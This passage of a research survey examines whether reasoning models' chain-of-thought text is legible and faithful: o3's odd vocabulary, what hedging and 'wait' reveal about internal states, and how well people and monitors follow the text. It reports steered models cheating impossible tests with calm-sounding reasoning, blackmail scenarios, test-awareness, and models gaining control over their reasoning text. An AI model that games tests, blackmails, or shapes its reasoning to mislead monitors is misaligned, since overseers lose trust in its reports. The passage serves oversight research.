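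1a3orn's last hypothesis is that the strange words appear when two habits a model has learned interfere with each other. People have a similar difficulty when they try to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue, but they can hesitate silently, while a model has to write something. If this hypothesis is right, the strange text is mostly a symptom of the conflict, and deleting it should probably do little harm, although 1a3orn makes no prediction about this.

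Conflicts of this kind should be most common on unusual questions, especially those that combine topics that normally appear separately in training, and should not increase much over training. The evidence doesn't fit this pattern well. Science questions are probably close to what o3 was trained on, but "marinade" was at least as common there as on the alignment tests. The changed uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" also became more common as training continued. Conflicting habits might still start some of the loops.

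### Before and after safety training

The metagaming research also allowed Schoen to compare o3 before and after safety training. Repetitive loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer in the reasoning from before safety training, although he had assumed that reinforcement learning on difficult tasks had produced all of the strangeness. The unusual vocabulary was already there. One example includes a concern that overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation", where "vantage" seems to mean something like a view or a record.

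Schoen concludes that safety training was largely responsible for the worst repetition. That training included fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about OpenAI's safety rules. The result surprised him, and nobody has explained why such examples would make a model repeat itself. OpenAI has released only a few complete transcripts from before safety training, so outsiders can't check how much rarer the repetition was then.

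If Schoen is right, the shifted meanings and the loops need separate explanations. The efficient-language, by-product and context-clearing hypotheses all attribute the strange text to outcome-based reinforcement learning. That training could explain the vocabulary, but the loops mostly appeared after it. Reinforcement learning may have made the words common, and later fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to get stuck on them.

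Schoen thinks that repeating identical words probably serves no function, but is certain that some other uses of the same words do. The fortieth "illusions" in a row probably adds no meaning, but "Redwood" is part of the meaning of a sentence about who might be running a test.

### How o3 reads its own vocabulary

Some users have put these words in prompts to find out what they mean to o3. In one informal test, a user asked for a new kind of sudoku and scattered words such as "marinade", "disclaim" and "overshadow" through the request. o3's visible reasoning did not mention them. When the user replaced them with random words, including "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", o3 commented on the strange phrase and treated it as a matter of style. The user suggested that the model's own odd words work like padding, shifting the activations slightly without carrying meaning.

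Another user repeated the test and got a weaker result. With the same random words, o3's only remark was about wanting "a more glitchy feel". With near-synonyms of its own words, such as "renounce" for "disclaim", it produced one brief, inaccurate remark. A puzzle with a glitch theme is also easier to imagine than one with a "disclaim" theme, which could explain the original difference. The users also saw only summaries of o3's reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the odd words. With so few runs, the test is only a reason to do a proper experiment.

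Nostalgebraist asked o3 to work out what "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" means. The model counted letters, tried synonyms and looked for a cipher. Partway through, it began writing the same words, repeated one 14-word phrase 14 times, and never noted the connection. This suggests that o3 can't explain the vocabulary. Schoen objects that o3 may still be able to use the words when it reasons, since OpenAI's models treat reasoning text and user messages as separate channels. The objection is reasonable, since Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 but couldn't describe its method.

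### One developer's history or a general tendency

GPT-5 shares some of o3's vocabulary. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that contains the sentence "Ear illusions" and has stray quotation marks where words should be. Readers have also found "marinade" and "overshadow" in GPT-5's reasoning.

A later OpenAI model was odd in a different way. The system card for a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, includes results from Apollo Research on how much of the reasoning was in non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese or Cyrillic:

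| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | About one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops. The increase over GPT-5 was about 34-fold, so it is unlikely to be noise. But using a foreign word with its usual meaning is a much smaller change than using "marinade" in a chemistry problem. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, and leave open how far such mixing counts as language drift.

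Schoen sees these models as examples of the shift in word meanings that he expects outcome-based reinforcement learning to cause by default. Besides OpenAI's models, he cites Meta's report on CWM and the poor readability of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. He worries that even moderate shifts can make it harder for people to spot misbehaviour. He doesn't predict that every model will write like o3 or invent a new language, and he thinks that easy remedies probably exist.

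Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn attribute the strange words mainly to how one developer, OpenAI, trained its models. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's reasoning text. If so, GPT-5 may have learned the word "illusions" from o3, and its appearance in both models adds little evidence of a general tendency. Nostalgebraist's main evidence is that other companies' models write more readable reasoning text. 1a3orn accepts that models may give words like "watchers" a special meaning, but considers this ordinary jargon. Schoen replies that the changes go well beyond jargon.

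The best evidence that the reasoning of other developers' models could become as unreadable as o3's has since weakened. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose reported frequent gibberish from DeepSeek-R1. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), Nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, but used a different company to host the model. GPT-4o rated each reasoning text for illegibility. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no text scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of Jose's had scored above 7.

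R1's share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the least readable text in Jose's experiment. A faulty installation of the model therefore explains most of the gibberish better than anything R1 learned in training. Jose found this convincing, but he still thinks his paper's evidence that models make some use of unreadable text is interesting. He also thinks his results for Alibaba's Qwen models may be less affected, though he isn't confident of that.

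Schoen's remaining examples are R1-Zero, CWM and the OpenAI models, which show that reinforcement learning can make reasoning text less readable in models from more than one company. The evidence that reinforcement learning shifts the meanings of individual words comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Why deleting the words is not enough

Deleting a word tests whether a trained model relies on it, but the dispute is about how the model came to use the word. Both sides could accept that deleting "Redwood" would hurt o3's performance and still disagree about whether the word became useful through a process that affects all such models or through an accident in OpenAI's training.

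Even as a test of function, deletion changes several things at once. It removes the word's meaning, the extra position at which the network can compute, and a pattern that the model is used to seeing in its own reasoning. Two further edits would help separate these effects. A researcher could replace the strange words with the same number of neutral filler tokens, or with plain English that expresses what they seem to mean. The hypotheses would then lead us to expect roughly the following losses in performance:

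| If the words are… | Delete | Replace with filler | Replace with plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| an efficient language | large | large | small, or none with longer text |
| by-products with no function | none | none | none |
| by-products that add computation | small | none | none |
| a way to clear the context | some | little, if the block is long enough | some, if the text returns to the old approach |
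| the result of random drift | large, where later steps use the word | large | none |

The table omits concealment and conflicting habits because their predictions are too vague. Using the last column also requires knowing what the words mean, which is hard for "watchers" and may be impossible for "marinade". Only OpenAI can edit o3's raw reasoning text, and its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b does not show the same vocabulary, according to Schoen.

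### An experiment that could settle it

To find out where the words come from, researchers would have to vary the training. They could take base models from several developers and fine-tune one copy of each on clear reasoning written by people and another on reasoning text from o3. Each copy would then go through several separate runs of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, all on the same difficult tasks. There would be no safety training until the end.

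The researchers would give every model the same prompts at regular intervals and record what selected words refer to. Using fixed prompts and comparing only passages on the same subject would make them less likely to mistake a change of topic for a change in a word's meaning. The selection should include ordinary words as well as rare ones, since frequency counts would miss an ordinary word used in an unusual sense, such as "watchers".

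If Schoen is right, words should change meaning in most runs, including those that started from clear human reasoning, and the words that change may differ between runs. If nostalgebraist and 1a3orn are right, most runs that started from clear reasoning should stay readable, and o3's vocabulary should persist mainly in the copies that learned from its text. Adding safety training to only half of the models at the end would show whether it causes repetitive loops outside OpenAI too.

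## What style reveals about a model's internal state

Odd word choices like "marinade" are rare even in o3's reasoning. Readers much more often see ordinary signs of a state of mind, such as "hmm, wait", "I'm fairly sure" or a run of capital letters. Whether these signs show anything about the model's internal state depends on how often the model writes them when it isn't in the state they suggest.

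Suppose that a model is undecided on 30% of questions, and that hesitant wording appears in 60% of undecided cases and 40% of settled ones (all invented figures). The probability that a hesitant model is undecided is then

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%,

only nine points higher than before anyone read the text. If hesitant wording appears in just 10% of settled cases, the same calculation gives 72%. What matters is the likelihood ratio,

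LR = P(sign | state present) / P(sign | state absent),

which is 1.5 in the first case and 6 in the second. Multiplying the odds of the state by this ratio gives the new odds. With a ratio of 1, the sign is worthless as evidence, however vivid it is.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports how often models hedged, or expressed uncertainty, in their answers. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Hedging was therefore a weak sign of error, and about three-quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge.

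These figures relate the wording of final answers to errors in those answers. They don't measure anything inside the model, and a model can be internally certain of a wrong answer.

### Weighing options

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that goes through the options one by one is still choosing among them. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. At many points in each reasoning text, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the activations so far. Forced answering made the model choose immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the option the reasoning had settled on, or replied "N/A" if there was none.

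On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor matched them only later. For a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's estimate did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

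To measure this, they compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rose over the course of the text. A difference near zero means that the two rose together:

| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's deliberation on the hard questions therefore seems to have been mostly real. The contrast is weaker for gpt-oss-120b.

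Part of the gap comes from the design. The probe always favours some option, while the monitor had to wait until the text gave a definite answer, so a gap would also appear if the text openly leaned towards B without settling on it. But there is separate evidence that much of R1's reasoning on the easy questions was unnecessary. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

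In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) also found that the answer and confidence of a model trained to forecast events were largely fixed before it began to reason. The reasoning made its forecasts only slightly more accurate.

Deliberative wording is better evidence of indecision when the question is hard for the model. Boppana and colleagues found a smaller gap between probe and monitor in the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, using the same MMLU-Redux questions. Careful comparison of options may therefore reflect real indecision in a small model even when the same wording from a large model does not.

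### When hesitation is real

Boppana and colleagues also had the monitor mark the steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Such turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others.

The paper's abstract states that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's estimate. The ratio of 2.25 supports only a weaker claim. The less confident responses were 59% of the total. If responses in both groups were equally long, finding a turning point at a random step would raise the probability that the response came from the less confident group to 76%.

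Sometimes the wording and the probe's prediction change together. On a question about what a line of Python 3 code outputs, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 began to discuss the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

But the researchers found no consistent relationship between the timing of turning points and shifts in the probe's estimate. On MMLU-Redux, R1's turning points were twice as frequent in the ten steps after a shift as at other times. This was not true on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the turning points seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the number of steps in the window. A turning point is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure during the response, but it doesn't show when the model's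 internal answer changed.

### Stated confidence

Confidence is easier to check when a model states it as a number. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model states 90% confidence for every answer and 60% are right, the error is 0.3.

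Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two reasoning models on factual questions. They trained a probe on the activations just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be right, using questions from only one set, TriviaQA. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Question set | Answers right | Error of stated confidence | Error of probe |
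|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

On the last set, the model was right about one time in 15, but its average stated confidence must have been roughly 70%. In one case, the question was which British city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York, with a confidence of 85%, although it had written that it was not entirely certain. The probe put the chance at 66%. (The answer is Glasgow.)

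The comparison is somewhat unequal. Xi and colleagues trained the probe to predict correctness, while the model's training rewarded right answers, not accurate confidence. The probe also mostly recognises which questions the model can answer. Given a right and a wrong answer by Qwen3-14B to the same question, it scored the right one higher only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contain much better information about the model's chances of answering a question correctly than its stated confidence does, but the probe does not show that the model uses this information.

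A model's stated confidence has an internal source. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly when it answered without written reasoning. They copied the activations at the first token after an answer from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence case. The model then stated lower confidence, although the question and answer in the high-confidence case were unchanged. Activations at that token explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Copying activations had a similar effect in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

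These results are compatible because stated confidence can reflect an internal assessment that is too optimistic or that concerns something other than accuracy. Xi and colleagues cite another finding by Kumaran, that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit or withhold an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. On this reading, "85%" mostly means that the model is ready to submit its answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a task in which a calculation used corrupted input. The activations contained clear information about the corruption, but the stated confidence worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the final output looked plausible.

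Hedged wording in the reasoning is also related to errors, but its meaning is disputed. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that hedges such as "might", "could" and "I think" were more common in incorrect reasoning. The paper interprets these hedges both as a sign that the model is less certain and as filler that replaces missing reasoning. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict more hedging in wrong answers.

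### What comes before "wait"

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied the sentences in which three open models with 32 billion parameters proposed an answer. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning texts, the model proposed only one answer, but did so about five to nine times on average. The next word after a proposal was "wait", "but", "hmm" or something similar at least half the time if the model went on to make another proposal, and about 2% of the time or less if it didn't.

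"Wait" is very good evidence that the model will continue writing, with a likelihood ratio of about 25, but much weaker evidence that it will change its answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) likewise found that over 90% of the reflections it examined confirmed the existing answer. Models also reflected more on easier problems, the opposite of what we would expect if reflection were mainly a sign of difficulty.

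Still, low confidence can make a model write the word. After each proposed answer, Cheng and colleagues added the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the model's number. They then calculated a direction for confidence,

v = (average activations, high confidence) − (average activations, low confidence).

Subtracting the confidence direction v at the end of a proposal raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. The researchers also derived a direction from backtracking itself. It affected backtracking about as much as v did but had much less effect on stated confidence, which suggests that v represents more than a tendency to write certain words.

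Cheng and colleagues point out that steering shows what effects a direction can have, but not how much the model normally relies on it. In the two models trained by reinforcement learning, activations further along the confidence direction were associated with stopping. In the third model, which was trained on R1's reasoning text instead, they were associated with a lower probability of backtracking words but not with stopping.

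Confident wording may also be partly a cause of the model's commitment. When the researchers added a confident sentence after a proposal, the model was more likely to finish soon than when they steered its activations. But replacing the proposal with a confidently worded one hardly changed the probability of a backtracking word.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output. The direction that most effectively induced backtracking came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Adding it made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, although the direction itself did not point towards those words. The original Llama model had nearly the same direction but did not backtrack when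 the researchers added it. Training on reasoning text had apparently linked an existing representation to backtracking.

We do not know what this direction represents. It was often present when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, so disturbing the activations may sometimes be enough to produce the word. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) likewise found features that predict the word and shape the reasoning after it, but only in one family of models.

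The same word can also have different functions. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the model is usually extending or reconsidering its reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually". After the jump, it is usually double-checking or summarising. People who read only the text cannot see the jump, so they have to guess the function from the surrounding words.

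A model that never writes "wait" may still have changed course. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their activations instead of in words. In 32% of cases, one answer led for at least three steps before another replaced it. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question. An ordinary model might make similar short revisions within its layers without writing about them.

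### Short and terse reasoning

Confidence can make reasoning shorter. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence direction after a proposed answer, the remaining text was on average 1,323 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it made the text 2,511 tokens longer. Adding a weak version from the first token shortened the reasoning by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

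For a given model and question, an unusually short text may therefore be a sign of confidence. Length is much harder to interpret between models, because a length penalty in training also shortens reasoning. The steering experiment measured the amount of text, not how clipped it was. Abbreviations and dropped verbs, like those in DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning, can come from imitating human notes, and there is little reason to read them as signs of confidence or haste.

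### Emotional tone

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a model's tone matches its internal representations of emotion. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral text. This gave them a direction in the model's activations for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

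They then steered the model during seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the tests. Raising the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1, relative to the usual size of the activations, increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The same change for "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

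One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The model cheated 30% of the time without steering, and every time when steered toward "desperate" at a strength of +0.05. In the published example, the text remains matter-of-fact. The model notes that one test is too slow, looks at the test data, finds that most of the lists increase in regular steps, and uses a formula that works only for such lists. The researchers saw no clear signs of desperation or any other emotion in the text.

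Subtracting "calm" instead, at the same strength, also made the model cheat every time, but its text included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to "CHEAT". The "desperate" direction could affect the tone too. In a blackmail scenario, it raised the blackmail rate to 72% and made the reasoning increasingly frantic.

A representation of desperation can therefore change what a model does without changing its tone. Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of this, but they do not report how often cheating after "desperate" steering came with calm text. To estimate a likelihood ratio, someone would have to rate the tone of many responses with and without steering, preferably without knowing which were steered.

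An unsteered example suggests that the mismatch isn't just a product of steering. As the model repeatedly failed the same kind of test, its activations moved further along the "desperate" direction, but its wording at these points was mild. For example, it remarked that the time limit "seems unreasonably strict".

A composed tone can accompany worse behaviour. When the researchers subtracted "nervous" from the model's activations in the blackmail scenario, the model blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral doubts. Its confident tone reflected a real change in its activations, but readers would have been wrong to find it reassuring.

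These directions represent emotion concepts relevant to the text at hand, including the emotions of users and fictional characters, rather than continuously tracking the model's own state. The "sad" direction may activate strongly just because the user's dog has died. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

### Whether models can choose their style

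A model's style might be trustworthy evidence of its internal state if the model could not control it, much as people trust a blush more than a smile because a blush is harder to fake. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models could rarely follow simple instructions about their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, and then continued to fail. By September, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning text better than its predecessor.

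Greater control weakens style as evidence because it allows wording to vary independently of the state. Take the more favourable case above, in which 60% of undecided and 10% of settled cases show hesitant wording. Suppose that in a share c of cases the model now chooses its wording for some other reason, and writes hesitantly in 30% of them whatever its state. The likelihood ratio becomes

LR = ( 0.6 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c ) / ( 0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c ).

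The ratio is 6 at c = 0. At c = 0.5 it falls to 2.25, and the probability that a hesitant model is undecided falls from 72% to 49%. At c = 1 the ratio is 1, so the wording gives no evidence about whether the model is undecided. The reader usually doesn't know c, so even the possibility of control makes the evidence harder to use. But OpenAI's tests measured whether models can change their wording when told to, not how often they do so unprompted.

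Style can be hard to control and still reveal little about a model's internal state. A person's accent is hard to suppress, but it reflects where they learned to speak, not what they are thinking. Much of a model's style, including R1's conversational first person, may similarly reflect its training rather than its current computation.

### Style as evidence of training

Style is more useful for identifying which models another model learned from. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the "teacher" model whose output was used to train a smaller "student" model. Shared sequences of words were unreliable, but sequences of parts of speech worked better because students tended to favour the same ones as their teachers. The researchers tested summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions, and chose from a fixed list of possible teachers.

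*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compared the probabilities that different models assigned to each step in a student model's reasoning. This comparison could "to some extent" identify the student's true teacher, but it requires access to the models' probabilities as well as the text.

A student model trained on a teacher model's reasoning text may learn more than the teacher's wording. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) trained a small Llama model on reasoning text from a model in the R1 family, then had both models read 128 of the teacher's texts. The student's ranking of the sentences by how much attention they received was closer to the teacher's after training than before. That was the only comparison, so reasoning text from a different teacher might have had much the same effect.

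Style also can't always show how two models are related. GPT-5's use of the word "marinade" in its reasoning is good evidence that it shares a history with o3, because unrelated models hardly ever use the word this way. But it doesn't show whether GPT-5 learned from o3's text.

Training history is easier to infer than a passing state, partly because it affects everything a model writes. An investigator can collect thousands of sentences from the same model and look for many different habits. Ten independent signs with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A moment of doubt may last only a sentence or two, and the signs in it are seldom independent, since a model that has just written "wait" may be more likely to write it again.

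## How well people and other models understand the text

A reader can misunderstand reasoning text even when it describes the model's computation accurately. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore argues that evidence of faithfulness doesn't by itself show that a monitor can use the text.

### Why the text is hard to follow

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a reasoning model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person forgets everything that has happened since they entered the room, and in each interval they can add only one word to the board. They would write whatever helps them continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out anything they can work out in their head, so an outsider could easily misread the board.

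On the divisor problem, for example, a model might write "Rem 147, then 21. Clean." A reader has to know that "rem" means remainder, that 21 is the remainder of 462 divided by 147, and that "clean" means 21 divides 147 exactly. The model doesn't need these explanations, because the question is still in its input and it can do the divisions within its layers.

Words or numbers can also have a private meaning. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a counting sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes each number from the earlier ones could store 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, if it added 10 whenever it wrote a number and subtracted 10 whenever it read one. It would still compute the sequence correctly, but anyone who took the stored numbers literally would get every one wrong. The example shows only that such a code is possible. In the edit tests,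 models often used altered numbers in their ordinary sense.

Sullivan and Koller quote a milder case, a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." Users call this style Claudish, and an online translator for it turns the sentence into "Only owners can merge." A reader of the original has to guess that "land" means the same as "merge" (adding a change to shared code) and that the second half repeats the first.

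Models write their reasoning differently in their thinking than in their output. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared the two in six models and found systematic differences in features such as self-talk, backtracking and signposting. For some models, one or two features were enough to distinguish reasoning in the thinking from reasoning in the output with over 90% accuracy.

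The length of reasoning texts also makes them hard to understand. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Another model labelled 65% of R1's steps as checking and refining its answer. Eighteen people each read three of R1's reasoning texts, one as plain text and two as interactive diagrams. When they estimated how much of the plain text was checking, their median error was 14.6 percentage points. Their estimates were nearly perfect with the diagrams, but this is weak evidence of better understanding because the diagrams displayed the correct figure.

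Readers also described R1's strategy better with the diagrams, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for plain text. But the diagrams did not consistently help them find the step where R1 became confident. Eleven of the 18 found it with plain text, 13 with one diagram and eight with the other.

### Which sentence led to which

To follow an argument, a reader needs to know which earlier steps a later step depends on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written about 15 school maths problems. For a given sentence, they removed one of the sentences before it and had the model write the given sentence again, always choosing the most probable token. If the new version had a different meaning, they counted the original as depending on the removed sentence.

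Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. In each, they had to pick which one of four marked sentences changed a later sentence when removed. They also saw how the replacement for the later sentence began. They were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a scientific background nor taking longer helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the answer they agreed on was right only 40% of the time.

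In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. For the target sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters.", the correct choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model begins its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The more obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

This example also shows a weakness of the test. Removing the restatement makes little difference because the problem still gives the length of a sprint. Removing the "Hmm" sentence changes what the model writes next, but not necessarily how it solves the problem. If two continuations are almost equally probable, even a trivial deletion can switch the model from one to the other. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting the effects of deletions, but not that they misunderstand the argument.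 Resampling many continuations would measure dependence better.

Participants scored 37.8% on R1's text but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Something in the Qwen questions must have drawn them to wrong options. They may have chosen sentences containing relevant facts that the model could still find elsewhere. With about 25 questions per model, a few such questions could account for much of the difference.

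### Useful text and readable text

The best text for training a model may be unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. They compared training on R1's reasoning text, summaries of it, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and correct derivations that a program assembled from the relevant facts. R1's text led to the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the program's derivations were among the least effective.

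A hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, then rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. On the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", R1's text scored 3.46, the summaries 4.55, the explanations 4.27 and the derivations 4.56. R1's text scored 4.65 for mental demand, and the other three all scored below 3.

Clarity and usefulness for training did conflict in these texts, but the texts also differed in length and content. The experiment doesn't show that making R1's text clearer would make it less useful for training, or that R1 would reason worse if it wrote more clearly. The ratings also measure how well people felt they understood the texts. People gave their highest score, 4.86, to the program's derivations for helping them see why "the model" reached its conclusion, although no model had written them.

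Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured what readers do with such text. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with R1's answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Each participant saw the answers with one kind of explanation or none:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
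|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning text accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points between two of them could easily be chance.

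Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found R1's reasoning text helpful, compared with 35.6% when they did not. But they judged the answers less accurately when they found the text helpful, getting 55.8% right compared with 66.7%.

### Whether a weaker model can use the text

Researchers often measure legibility by asking a capable model whether a text looks clear. *CLORE* (2026) has three commercial models estimate what percentage of a text is illegible or irrelevant, and averages the results. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a judge gave one trained model an average legibility score of 94.1. Training only for correct answers lowered the score by just 2.1 points from the original model's. A capable judge may fill in skipped steps, and so rate a text as clear that a weaker reader could not follow.

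Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead tested whether weaker models could use the text. They collected reasoning text from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. They gave the first part of each text to one of two small models, Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, and let it finish the problem. Their main measure, *transfer utility*, is the small model's average accuracy over all the cuts:

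transfer utility = (1/|X|) × Σ_x a(x),

where a(x) is its accuracy after seeing the first x% of the text, and X is the set of 50 cuts from 2% to 100%.

In an invented example with cuts at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, a small model scores 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% with one text, for a transfer utility of 70%. With another text it scores 20%, 20%, 30% and 90%, for a transfer utility of 40%. Both texts eventually produce high scores, but the first is useful much earlier.

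The 12 models ranked as follows, with 1 for the shortest text and the highest transfer utility:

| Model | Own accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
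| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

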